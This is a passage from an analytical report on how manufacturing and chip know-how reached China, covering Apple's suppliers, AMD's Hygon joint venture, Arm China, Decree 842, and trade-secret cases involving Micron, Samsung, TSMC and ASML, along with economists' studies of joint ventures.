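But the review looks mainly at the companies and consumers in the trade. Nokia and BlackBerry had no say in how Apple trained its suppliers but had to compete with the results, just as Volkswagen did with Tesla's Shanghai factory. Apple's profits also don't reflect the US government's interest in where factories and skilled engineers are. The review treats that interest as a pretext for protectionism. It could be one in many cases, but a country that might have to replace its electronics suppliers during a conflict has a real problem, whoever profited beforehand.

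Other critics think McGee gives Apple too much credit. Drawing on more than a decade of reporting in Taiwan and China, Chen argues in *Did Tim Cook Create China's Manufacturing Dominance?* that Apple's deepest investments went to Taiwanese suppliers, and that China's strongest technology companies grew out of Shenzhen's own smartphone industry. A review in the Taipei Times (2025) credits Chinese local governments, which worked with Taiwanese suppliers such as Foxconn to create the industrial base that attracted Apple.

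The ownership of Apple's suppliers somewhat supports this view. In 2018, 41 of the companies on Apple's supplier list had their headquarters in mainland China or Hong Kong, compared with 37 in the United States, according to a Nikkei count in McGee's slides. But the list had about 200 names, so most suppliers were still foreign.

McGee accepts much of this. He calls Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, "the Henry Ford of Asia" and says Gou was the first to see that working for Apple was worth the trouble because of what a supplier could learn. He also told WBUR that Chinese officials built eight-lane highways between factories and ports, and that Apple relied on about 220 million migrant workers who could move to wherever a factory needed them for the season. He differs from Chen in ranking Apple's influence above Taiwan's.

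No data could settle that ranking, because the contributions depended on one another. Without Apple, China would probably still have become very good at assembling electronics in large numbers, because Foxconn and its competitors were already moving there to build computers for Dell and Compaq. But China would probably have taken longer to learn to machine metal and shape glass to Apple's standards by the million, because no other customer was asking for that. Apple's rivals would then have had fewer suppliers able to match the iPhone's hardware, at least for some years.

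### Keeping know-how from leaving for India

Factories began assembling iPhones in India in 2017, mainly to avoid Indian tariffs on imported phones. McGee says Apple approved a larger move after a Covid lockdown in 2022 stopped much of its production around Shanghai. Most of the work in India is still final assembly of components from the Chinese supply chain. Foxconn planned dormitories there for 30,000 workers, about 1 percent as many as the three million people who make Apple products in China.

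Beijing has reportedly tried to slow the move. The Jamestown Foundation says the government has denied exit visas to companies' employees, most notably at Foxconn, to block transfers of technology and labour to India and Southeast Asia. In 2025, news outlets also reported that equipment bound for India had been delayed and that Foxconn had recalled several hundred Chinese engineers from its Indian plants. Supply-chain security rules that China published in early 2026 let officials examine business decisions that could harm Chinese suppliers. The Jamestown Foundation thinks officials could use these rules to stop foreign companies from leaving.

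If the reports are right, Chinese officials believe that experienced engineers and specialised machines are hard to replace. That fits McGee's claim that the know-how matters more than cheap labour. But the government would also want to protect jobs and keep leverage over Apple and India, so the reports don't prove his claim.

### Contract manufacturers and the Chinese military

The Jamestown Foundation published its brief in June 2026 out of concern that know-how from foreign clients could be used in weapons. It examined two Chinese contract manufacturers, Luxshare and BYD Electronics, and two Taiwanese ones, Foxconn and Inventec. It gave most weight to defence contracts and to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. It gave less weight to state research projects, and less still to links to the Communist Party and public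 statements of loyalty.

The Chinese suppliers have closer ties to the military. BYD, the parent of BYD Electronics, makes engines that the army has used in armoured personnel carriers, and it has a partnership with the country's largest developer of missiles and rockets. In 2020 a Luxshare subsidiary obtained a certificate to develop and produce weapons components. The Jamestown Foundation calls this "strong evidence" that the subsidiary has made such parts, but admits that it is unclear whether it did. The certificate shows only that the subsidiary was allowed to make them and probably wanted to.

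The evidence is thinner for the Taiwanese companies. The brief found no sign that the military buys directly from either. One of the main links it cites is that Foxconn buys packaging from a defence contractor, but this gives the military no phone technology. Foxconn's joint research with universities that do defence work is more relevant, because knowledge could pass to the universities. Foxconn also has about 16,000 Party members in almost 1,000 branches, but nearly every private company in China has to allow Party organisations.

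None of this evidence traces a technology from Apple or any other Western client into a weapon, or shows that Apple's training has strengthened the Chinese military. Such a transfer could still have happened without leaving public evidence, particularly if engineers carried the knowledge from one project to another. The brief covers four selected companies and does not compare them with similar manufacturers that had no foreign clients, so it cannot show that work for foreigners made military ties more likely or more useful. It does give clients good reason to check what else their manufacturers do, especially if they use BYD or Luxshare.

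## Processor designs: AMD's joint venture with Hygon

Apple's suppliers learned by making parts alongside Apple's engineers. The American chip company Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) instead licensed a finished processor design to a joint venture in China in 2016. Hygon, the Chinese side of the venture, was selling processors based on that design by 2018. The US government cut off AMD's help in 2019, so the case tests what a company can do with a licensed design without the licensor's help.

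### Why AMD needed the money

AMD and Intel are the two main makers of x86 processors. x86 is the set of basic commands that these processors understand, and most software for servers and personal computers depends on it. When Lisa Su became AMD's chief executive in October 2014, the company's debts were growing, its shares had fallen to around $3, and some analysts expected bankruptcy. Three weeks later in Beijing, a vice minister urged her to find a Chinese partner (O'Keeffe and Spegele 2019, *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'*, Wall Street Journal). In February 2016, AMD signed a deal with a group that included Sugon, a supercomputer maker that also supplied the Chinese military.

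AMD would receive $293 million as the venture reached agreed milestones, plus a royalty on each sale. AMD contributed patents but no cash, and its partner paid the running costs, according to AMD's annual report for 2019. The licence brought in about $200 million by the end of that year: $88 million in 2016, $52 million in 2017 and $60 million in 2019. AMD received another $86 million in 2018 from a separate development agreement, though Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* lists it with the licence income.

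These sums mattered most at the start. The $52 million was 41 percent of AMD's operating income in 2017, while the $60 million was less than 10 percent in 2019. In April 2016 AMD also completed the sale of majority stakes in two factories, in China and Malaysia, to a buyer backed by a Chinese state fund, for $371 million. Cutress and Wilson (2020), in *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*, regard the licence as a safety net, because AMD's own processors with the new "Zen" design soon sold well. This was less clear in February 2016, when AMD had not yet sold any Zen chips.

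### One venture, two companies

AMD and its partner, an investment company called THATIC, set up two companies with different owners:

| | HMC | Hygon |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's share | 51 percent | 30 percent |
| THATIC's share | 49 percent | 70 percent |
| What it received | AMD's core design and a suggested chip layout | The floorplan, a map of where each block sits on the chip |
| What it did | Approved changes and ordered the chips | Proposed changes, packaged the chips and sold them |

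AMD's engineers at HMC could reject any change that Hygon proposed. HMC then had GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, make the chips, which HMC sold to Hygon. According to Cutress and Wilson, HMC did not give Hygon the source code from which engineers generate a chip's circuits. Hygon was therefore in a similar position to the train makers, which received drawings without the reasoning behind them.

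The split solved several problems. AMD depends on Intel's patents for x86, and Design-Reuse's *AMD Licenses x86 To China* reported that AMD's agreement with Intel did not let it pass the technology on, but AMD could argue that a company it controlled was not an outsider. The American committee that reviews foreign investments could block a Chinese purchase of an American chip company, but had no clear authority over a joint venture abroad. Hygon's majority Chinese ownership let the partners call the processor Chinese, which helped it win government customers.

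AMD also removed the parts of the design that needed an export licence, such as its encryption technology. AMD said it had briefed US agencies from 2015, that none had objected before the venture was formed, and that the Commerce Department had told it the technology was not restricted. O'Keeffe and Spegele report that Pentagon officials tried to undo the deal from early 2016, and that the Commerce Department wrote to AMD in June 2017 saying it suspected a breach of export controls. These accounts are compatible if the objections came too late to stop the signing. The Treasury, which leads the investment committee, agreed with AMD that the deal was outside the committee's powers. Fortune (2019) reports that AMD accused the Journal of errors and omissions and that the newspaper stood by its story.

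### How closely the chips matched

Hygon called its first processors Dhyana. Feldman (2018), in *China Begins Domestic Production of AMD Server CPUs*, described them as reportedly identical to AMD's EPYC server chips apart from identification numbers. Cutress and Wilson later tested an 8-core computer and a server with two 32-core processors, and found the same core layout and cache (fast on-chip memory) sizes as in AMD's chips.

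Cutress and Wilson also found that Hygon's chips differed from AMD's in using Chinese encryption standards and running many instructions more slowly. These included some additions and subtractions, which the chip could start once per clock cycle instead of twice. The pair suspected that AMD had slowed the instructions to satisfy US export rules, but AMD would not discuss it. They report that in ordinary benchmarks the 8-core chip mostly scored between AMD's own 6-core and 8-core models of the same generation. It was an early sample, and some software failed to recognise its features, so the finished product may have done better.

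AMD did transfer intellectual property, since its accounts record a licence and a contribution of patents, but most of it went to a company that AMD controlled. Robert Spalding, a retired US general, therefore overstated the transfer when he told the Journal that the deal gave China "the keys to the kingdom". TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019), a column by a consultant to Western chip companies, went too far the other way in replying that "no IP really changed hands". It also argued that Sugon mainly wanted a way to call AMD's products domestic.

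The column's better argument is that China already had another source of x86 technology. VIA, a Taiwanese company with its own x86 licence, founded the joint venture Zhaoxin with the Shanghai government in 2013, and VIA's design team worked there. But in 2019 Zhaoxin was still selling low-end processors. The right to make x86 chips was evidently worth much less than a good design, which AMD supplied.

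### What Hygon did without AMD

In June 2019 the Commerce Department put THATIC, Sugon and both joint companies on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a listed company without a licence. The department noted that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its computers. Hygon kept the design it had but lost the help of AMD's engineers, and HMC could no longer freely order chips from GlobalFoundries.

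A few weeks before the listing, Su had said at a trade show that AMD was not licensing anything beyond the first Zen generation, so the listing probably did not deprive Hygon of a newer design. It did end AMD's help with the first-generation design, and Cutress and Wilson thought the whole arrangement might be "in limbo if not defunct".

THATIC, renamed Hygon Information Technology, survived. It listed its shares in Shanghai in 2022, and its revenue grew from about 2.3 billion yuan in 2021 to 9.2 billion in 2024. It also sells AI chips. The growth shows that Hygon found somewhere to have its processors made. The TechNode column had described this as very difficult because engineers fit a design to one factory's process. The growth is weaker evidence of Hygon's skill as a designer, because Chinese state customers were under pressure to replace American processors, and a compatible chip that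 ran their existing software could sell well even if it was slow.

Sun Ninghui, who headed the computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had compared the plan with the approach taken to high-speed trains, which was to bring in a foreign technology, absorb it, then innovate. The public tests show little sign of innovation. Tom's Hardware's *China's dual 16-core Hygon CPU server rack barely outperforms a quad-core Skylake* describes a Hygon server, still based on the 2017 Zen design, that barely beat an old four-core Intel laptop chip in an AI benchmark. Neowin reported another weak result in *It took two Chinese Zen-based Hygon 8C/16T CPUs to beat a real AMD Ryzen chip*. But both tests used Hygon's older products, so they cannot show how good its newest ones are.

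News reports in 2025 described plans for a 128-core Hygon processor, with four times as many cores as the company's first server chip. Building it would take considerable engineering because the cores have to share memory and power, but it would not by itself prove that Hygon can design a better core, since a company can put more copies of an old core on a chip. The best evidence of a better core would be an independent measurement of how much work Hygon's latest core does per clock cycle, compared with the first Zen. AMD released four more major generations of Zen between 2019 and 2024.

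So the licence gave Hygon a product it could adapt, maintain and sell for years, and Hygon may also have learned skills beyond these. A licence did not guarantee even a lasting product. The American chip company Qualcomm contributed a server processor to a similar venture with the province of Guizhou in 2016. The Fab's *Technology Transfer* says the partners had invested up to $570 million and produced one chip in limited numbers before they began closing the venture in April 2019, after Qualcomm left the server processor business worldwide.

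The deal does not seem to have hurt AMD. Its sales to customers in China rose from $974 million in 2017 to $1.7 billion in 2019, although they might have risen further without Hygon. The deal mainly hurt the US government, because when it later restricted Sugon's access to American processors, Sugon had a domestic supplier with a fairly modern design. Sugon would probably not have had one if AMD had refused the deal.

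### Arm China: losing control of the company

In 2018 the British chip designer Arm, whose designs are in nearly all smartphones, sold 51 percent of its Chinese subsidiary, Arm China, to a group of investors for $775 million. In June 2020 Arm China's board voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu refused to leave. He held the company seal, which serves as a company's signature in China, and was still the company's registered legal representative, so the owners needed almost two years to replace him.

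Arm kept developing its main processor designs outside China, which limited what its affiliate, Arm China, could do without it. But Arm China handled Arm's sales in the country, and before its 2023 share listing Arm warned investors that it did not control the affiliate, which provided about a quarter of its revenue. AMD's 51 percent stake in HMC gave it more control over its design than Arm had over its Chinese sales. Neither company's contracts could protect it from every decision by a government or a local manager.

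### Foreign chip designs under Decree 842

China revised its rules on chip layout-designs, the three-dimensional arrangements of a chip's components and wiring, in July 2026. The revised rules, the State Council's *集成电路布图设计保护条例* (2026), or Decree 842, took effect on 15 October. An owner has to register a layout within two years of first selling it anywhere, and protection normally lasts ten years.

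On 30 November the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and USTR warned American companies about six new Chinese decrees, including Decree 842. The other five include penalties for companies that obey certain foreign sanctions or move away from Chinese suppliers, and limits on sending technology abroad. In their advisory, the agencies said the measures "mark a significant deterioration in China's investment climate" (Stan, 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). They raised two concerns about Decree 842.

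The first was cancellation, which anyone can now request from China's patent office, CNIPA, for example on the grounds that a registered layout is not original. If CNIPA agrees, the law treats the right as if it had never existed. A Chinese company accused of copying can therefore respond by challenging the registration. Patent law in many countries allows the same defence. Owners can appeal a cancellation to a court, but it is uncertain how much an appeal would help a foreign owner, given how AMSC fared in Chinese courts.

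The second was licensing without the owner's consent. CNIPA can grant such a licence in a national emergency, for the public interest, or after a court or competition authority finds that the owner abused a monopoly. In the first two cases the decree allows only non-commercial use for a public purpose, so a competitor could not sell chips under the licence. The user has to pay a reasonable fee and cannot pass the licence on, and the owner can challenge both the licence and the fee in court.

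China already had this power under its 2001 rules, which allowed licences in an emergency or for the public interest. That would explain why CNIPA (2026), in its official account of the changes, mentions cancellation at anyone's request but not licensing. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property also permits such licences for chip layouts, within much the same limits. CNIPA presents the revision as stronger protection, and the revision does add damages of up to five times the loss for serious deliberate copying. The Chinese chip news site ijiwei had published a draft by early 2025, so the revision did not begin as a response to the disputes of 2026. USITO, an American technology industry group, found no new technology transfer requirements in the decree (*China Revises Regulations on the Protection of Layout Designs of Integrated Circuits*, 2026).

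Another clause strengthens the US concern. It lets China take "corresponding measures" against a country that discriminates against it in protecting chip layouts. Officials could use that clause in a trade dispute, and CNIPA's account omits it. But the advisory's two examples of China using its new rules both involved a different decree and European investigations. China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory on 1 December as a smear and called the measures defensive, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

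Layout protection is only a small part of how a company like AMD defends its designs. It does not cover ideas or methods, and the decree lets anyone copy a layout to analyse it and then create an original design from what they learn. An owner that registers a layout must also show CNIPA the original parts, which members of the public can ask to see on paper. Patents, contracts and secrecy protect the more valuable parts of a processor design, above all the source code that AMD reportedly kept from Hygon.

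## Memory chips and chipmaking: know-how carried by staff

Hygon got a processor design from AMD but still needed another company to manufacture the chips. Manufacturing is harder to license because so much of it is know-how. In the best-known disputes over chipmaking, engineers left Micron, Samsung, TSMC or ASML, and their knowledge reached Chinese companies or laboratories. Courts then had to decide whether the engineers had taken documents or only their experience.

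### Why a recipe is not enough

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away what is not needed and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, then start on the next layer. Samsung's process for 18-nanometre DRAM, the memory that holds whatever a computer is working on, takes about 600 steps. The company's "process recipe plan" lists each step with its machine and settings, according to a column by 박 (2026), in *[기자수첩] 1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까*. Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won, about $1.2 billion, developing the process.

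Small errors add up over hundreds of steps. If each of 600 steps worked 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 55 percent of the chips would get through all of them without a fault. If each step worked 99.99 percent of the time, 94 percent would. Real faults don't follow this simple pattern exactly, but this compounding is why engineers spend months on tiny improvements.

A chipmaking recipe records the settings that worked. It usually leaves out the failed trials, and it does not explain how to adjust those settings for different machines. An experienced engineer can work out those adjustments, so the recipe is most useful to a company that has also hired people who used it.

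### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company, set out to make DRAM in 2016 but had no manufacturing process of its own, so it paid United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, to develop one. According to a 2018 US indictment, UMC had hired the head of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the largest American memory maker. He recruited engineers from his old company, and one of them took more than 900 confidential files. The former subsidiary head later became Jinhua's president.

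The alleged theft therefore had two stages. Staff brought Micron's secrets to UMC, and UMC passed them to Jinhua under the development contract. Five decisions followed, and they differ a great deal as evidence:

| Decision | Who made it | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Export ban on Jinhua, October 2018 | US Commerce Department | Officials saw a risk to national security |
| Indictment, November 2018 | A grand jury that heard only the prosecution | There was enough evidence for a trial |
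| UMC's guilty plea, October 2020 | UMC and the prosecutors, with a judge's approval | UMC had received and possessed a stolen trade secret |
| Settlement with Micron, December 2023 | The two companies | Nothing about who was right |
| Jinhua's acquittal, February 2024 | A judge sitting without a jury | Prosecutors had not proved Jinhua's guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

UMC's guilty plea is good evidence for the first stage, because companies rarely admit to crimes they could easily disprove. But the plea is narrow. UMC announced that it had admitted one count and that prosecutors had agreed to drop the conspiracy charges, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. It paid a $60 million fine and promised to help prosecute Jinhua, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*.

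Even with that help, prosecutors failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports the ruling. The acquittal is consistent with UMC's plea, because UMC could have used a stolen secret without telling its customer where it came from. It also does not establish that Jinhua knew nothing.

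Micron said only that it had reached a "global settlement agreement" and that the companies had dismissed all litigation between them (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*). The terms are secret, and Micron had reasons to settle that were largely unrelated to the strength of its case. In 2018 a court in Jinhua's home province temporarily barred Micron from selling 26 products in China, after UMC and Jinhua sued it over patents. In 2023 the Chinese government told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's chips.

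The export ban hurt Jinhua far more than the courts did; no American court fined the company. The ban cut it off from American equipment, parts, materials and technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *UMC to Pay U.S. Justice Department $60 Million for Infringing Micron's IP*. Jinhua had built a factory costing more than $5 billion and was about to start production when American equipment makers withdrew their engineers. UMC stopped its development work, and Jinhua never became a significant DRAM maker.

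Jinhua's acquittal came more than five years after the ban and did not lift it. The Commerce Department can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests, without proving theft. Jinhua might have failed anyway, since it was a newcomer that depended on one partner for its technology. But CXMT, another Chinese company that entered the DRAM business in 2016, kept its access to most American equipment in those years and succeeded.

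### Samsung and CXMT

South Korean prosecutors say ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a chipmaker based in Hefei, had a written plan called "Project Hefei". According to the summary of leaked court documents in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*, CXMT planned to obtain Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018.

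The fullest account of the case is a summary of Korean press reports by 채 (2026), *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. CXMT offered Samsung staff at least double their pay after tax, and some received guarantees of up to 3 billion won, more than $2 million. CXMT's own first recipe was poor. In September 2016 a Samsung process engineer named Park allegedly copied Samsung's recipe by hand onto twelve notebook pages and then joined CXMT. At about fifty steps a page, the notes must have been terse and would have meant little to anyone who did not already know the process.

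Investigators came across the case by accident. In 2022, while looking into a separate leak of technology for machines that deposit films, they seized a server that held a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. Prosecutors have since brought a series of cases. In December 2025 they charged ten people at once, five of them in custody, according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station 96.3 Jack FM.

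| Person | Role at CXMT | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | First head of development | Seven years in prison at first, six on appeal; the Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 |
| Jeon | Planned equipment purchases | Seven years in April 2026, cut to five on 22 October |
| Yang and other engineers | Later development team | On trial; most deny knowing that the recipe was stolen |
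| Park | Process engineer said to have copied the recipe | In hiding in China, with an Interpol notice against him |

The Supreme Court objected that the lower court had failed to rule separately on acquiring the secrets, using them and passing them on, but it did not clear Kim. In July, *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야* (유, 2026) reported a sentence of six years and four months, which may be the result of his new trial.

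Most of the remaining defendants say that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their memories and experience. If so, CXMT still acquired Samsung's technology, but largely as know-how, which is much harder to punish. The photographs are the best evidence against this account. According to the court report *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026), prosecutors also point out that CXMT's recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after it hired a specialist in ion implantation. CXMT hardly changed the order of the steps after that. It is not clear whether the specialist was Park.

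Jeon's testimony made headlines but is weaker evidence. In September he told the appeal court that he had been "100 percent" certain the recipe was Samsung's, because CXMT had ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once in 2018. He said no company would do that without a recipe that was sure to work. But he bought equipment for a living and said he knew nothing about the 18-nanometre process itself. On 1 October he told the same court that he had only suspected a leak. He also said at his first trial that engineers could rebuild such a recipe from memory, then said on appeal that they could not. The judges shortened his sentence partly because he was helping in the other cases, so he had a reason to say what prosecutors wanted to hear.

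Even with the recipe, CXMT did not mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM until 2023, five years later than planned, though it had been selling less advanced DRAM since 2019. It was the first Chinese company to mass-produce the 18-nanometre kind and the fourth in the world. The delay suggests that CXMT still had a great deal to learn beyond the recipe, although the new factory and the pandemic may also have slowed it down.

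CXMT also legally acquired technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, but these were several generations behind Samsung's process. With state money, Qimonda's documents and well-paid Korean engineers, CXMT would probably have reached 18 nanometres eventually without the stolen recipe. Samsung took five years to get there with far more experience, so the recipe could easily have saved CXMT several years.

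Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won (about $3.7 billion) in sales in 2024 alone. CXMT's entire revenue that year was about $3.4 billion. The estimate can be right only if it also counts the lower prices Samsung had to accept because of the extra competition, and even then only if nearly everything CXMT achieved was due to the theft.

CXMT, which has listed its shares in Shanghai, is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, after Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Its share of global DRAM revenue reached 10 percent for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 박's column. Its third-quarter revenue was forecast in October at 23 trillion won, about seven times the figure a year earlier. Much of that growth comes from a worldwide memory shortage that has raised prices for every producer. People in the industry estimate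 the Korean lead at around three years in some products, including high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used with AI chips.

### TSMC and SMIC

This pattern began before CXMT. Richard Chang ran a Taiwanese chipmaker until Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, bought it in 2000. He then founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in Shanghai and hired heavily from TSMC. TSMC sued in 2003, claiming that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC settled the case in 2005 for $175 million.

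TSMC sued again in 2006 because it believed SMIC was still using its secrets. In November 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused them and broken the earlier settlement. Before the court set damages, SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC about 8 percent of its shares. Chang resigned. The jury's finding is stronger evidence than anything the courts established against Jinhua, although a civil jury has to find only that a claim is more likely true than not.

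Even with the secrets, SMIC remained several years behind TSMC. Its later progress owed more to lawfully hiring Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, whom it appointed joint chief executive in 2017. About two years later, SMIC began mass production of 14-nanometre chips, its most advanced until then. Liang had earlier moved from TSMC to Samsung, and Taiwanese judges had barred him from working there until the end of 2015. No court has found that he brought TSMC's secrets to SMIC, and he may not have needed them, since he had led this kind of work twice before.

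### Former ASML staff and lithography

The Dutch company ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. It has never sold one to a customer in China. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen.

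Public records and named sources confirm only part of this account. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, works at a state institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Government documents show that China has recruited chip experts abroad since 2019 with signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). ASML says that former employees remain bound by confidentiality clauses but that it cannot control where they work. None of this evidence shows that Lin or anyone else used ASML's secrets.

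The evidence for the prototype itself comes from unnamed sources. Two people told Reuters that it was complete in early 2025 and filled nearly a whole factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. They said the team had salvaged parts from old ASML machines and that recruits worked under false names, which a second person independently confirmed. The Chinese government and Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the work, did not respond to questions.

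According to the same people, copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The prototype's weaknesses fit that claim. It produces light, which is Lin's field, but falls short mainly in its optics, which ASML buys from the German company Carl Zeiss. About 100 recent graduates also take lithography parts apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, apparently to build practical experience that the project could not get by hiring.

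In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment in a trade secrets case involving a former engineer. The case concerned software, not EUV machines. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and continued his business in Beijing with government support, according to court documents cited by Reuters. Reuters could not establish whether ASML had taken legal action against anyone in the Shenzhen project.

*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a July 2026 report by Potkin, cites one unnamed source who said China has also started making immersion machines, an older kind of lithography machine that prints through a layer of water. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. The report does not mention former ASML staff. JP Morgan analysts noted that a handful of machines is little evidence of whether they can run reliably for thousands of wafers.

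### Foreign-owned chip plants in China

Foreign companies have also trained chip workers inside China for years. Samsung makes NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix, the other large Korean memory company, makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. TSMC makes processors and other logic chips in Nanjing. All three own their plants without a Chinese partner.

These plants must have taught thousands of people to run and repair advanced machines, and some of them will have moved to Chinese chipmakers. Nobody seems to have counted these moves the way Bai and colleagues did for car workers. The court cases suggest a limit to what the plants passed on. When CXMT wanted an 18-nanometre process, it paid a great deal for engineers from Samsung in South Korea, although SK Hynix had been making DRAM in Wuxi for about ten years. Companies typically develop a process at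 home and send the finished version abroad, so local staff learn to keep a line running but get much less practice in creating a new process.

Employees in China can still access confidential files. A former employee of SK Hynix's office in China went to prison for leaking information to a Chinese firm after printing or photographing documents from SK Hynix's internal server (Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm* (2026)).

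The plants depend on American equipment, so the US government has influence over their future. Until the end of 2025 all three companies had a standing US authorisation to import it, but the government withdrew this and now approves shipments a year at a time. On 9 December 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix were still waiting for their 2027 approvals, according to 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*. Both had been upgrading their Chinese NAND lines while they could (Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks grow*).

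The annual defence bill, whose text a House committee published on 8 December, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. It would exempt existing plants in China if their owners' headquarters and ultimate parent company are outside China and other "countries of concern". The exemption does not replace the yearly approvals.

Those approvals have already affected investment in the United States. Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK Hynix, planned to spend $45 billion on two NAND factories in New York State and to raise part of the money by expanding the plant in Dalian. The US government withheld approval for the Dalian equipment. On 4 December Reuters reported that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, but the company says it has made no final decision.

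## What joint ventures did across Chinese industry

The cases of cars, trains, turbines, phones and chips became famous because large sums or national prestige were at stake, so they are not a random sample of Chinese industry. Most joint ventures made ordinary goods, and in 2002 more of them made textiles than transport equipment of any kind. Four groups of economists have studied joint ventures, or the technology-for-market-access policy behind many of them, across all of manufacturing or the whole economy. Their work helps show whether the famous cases are typical. It also addresses whether a deal that benefits a foreign company also benefits its home country, which no single case can settle.

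### Which Chinese firms became partners

Jiang, Keller, Qiu and Ridley studied joint ventures in China from 1998 to 2007 in *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*. They matched the commerce ministry's list of joint ventures and their Chinese owners with yearly business statistics and patent records. The statistics leave out manufacturers with sales below 5 million yuan, but the firms they cover made about 90% of industrial sales. The number of joint ventures in the data peaked at 3,242 in 2003.

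Foreign investors tended to choose Chinese companies that were already doing well. Partners were larger, younger and more productive than other firms, exported more, and had more patents and new products. They were also more likely to receive subsidies, which Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of political connections. State-owned companies were less attractive to investors unless they were as productive as their private competitors. The car industry was unusual in that its Chinese partners were state-owned.

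To allow for this selection, the researchers measured how much each partner changed after its venture began and subtracted the change over the same years in firms without a foreign partner. This comparison is fair only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the ventures. That seems reasonable, because their trends did not clearly differ before the ventures, although firms with fast-rising productivity were somewhat more likely to become partners.

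### Gains inside and outside the ventures

Before 2002, joint ventures were more than 50 percent more productive than other firms in the same industry and region. This lead shrank by about two fifths after China joined the WTO, perhaps because Chinese competitors were catching up. These figures do not show how much the foreign owner contributed, because the ventures were new companies with no earlier performance to compare.

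The Chinese partners gained much less. On average, their productivity rose about 7 percent and their patenting about 6 percent. A newer statistical method, which allows the effect to differ between early and late ventures, gives 15 percent for productivity and 5 percent for patents. Productivity here means the revenue a firm gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials, so part of the gain could come from higher prices rather than better engineering, although the researchers adjusted for differences in markups.

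Small, young and private partners gained the most. For wholly state-owned partners, the estimated effect on productivity is negative but too imprecise to show a real loss. This fits the complaint that China's state carmakers relied on the dividends from their ventures, and it suggests that evidence from the car industry understates how much a more typical partner learned. A private company could gain a great deal. In 2003, for example, Huawei formed a venture with the American network company 3Com, which let the venture use its technology.

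Jiang and colleagues also report larger gains for partners of American, British and German investors, and attribute them to those countries' more advanced technology. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested 27 places of origin for both productivity and patents and reported the ones that passed a lenient significance test. That many tests would produce a handful of such results by chance.

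Chinese firms outside the ventures benefited as well. For each additional percentage point of an industry's sales held by joint ventures, other Chinese firms in that industry were about 0.9 percent more productive before 2002 and 1.5 percent afterwards. The ventures' average share was about 5 percent in the early years and 4 percent later, so the total benefit rose from roughly 4.5 to 6 percent. The researchers calculate that these spillovers explain about 5 percent of average productivity growth between 1998 and 2007. They call this sizeable, though other causes explain most of the growth. The estimate excludes gains by the ventures' suppliers, which began only after 2001.

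Spillovers grew even as China dropped the joint venture requirement in many industries. The study's main explanation is that WTO membership made Chinese policy more predictable, so foreign companies were more willing to bring better technology. Chinese firms may also have become better at using the technology they saw, and the ventures formed after 2001 may more often have been ones that both sides wanted. Tariff cuts, privatisation and the opening of particular industries do not explain the increase, because it remained after the study accounted for them.

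### Chinese growth and American losses in the same industries

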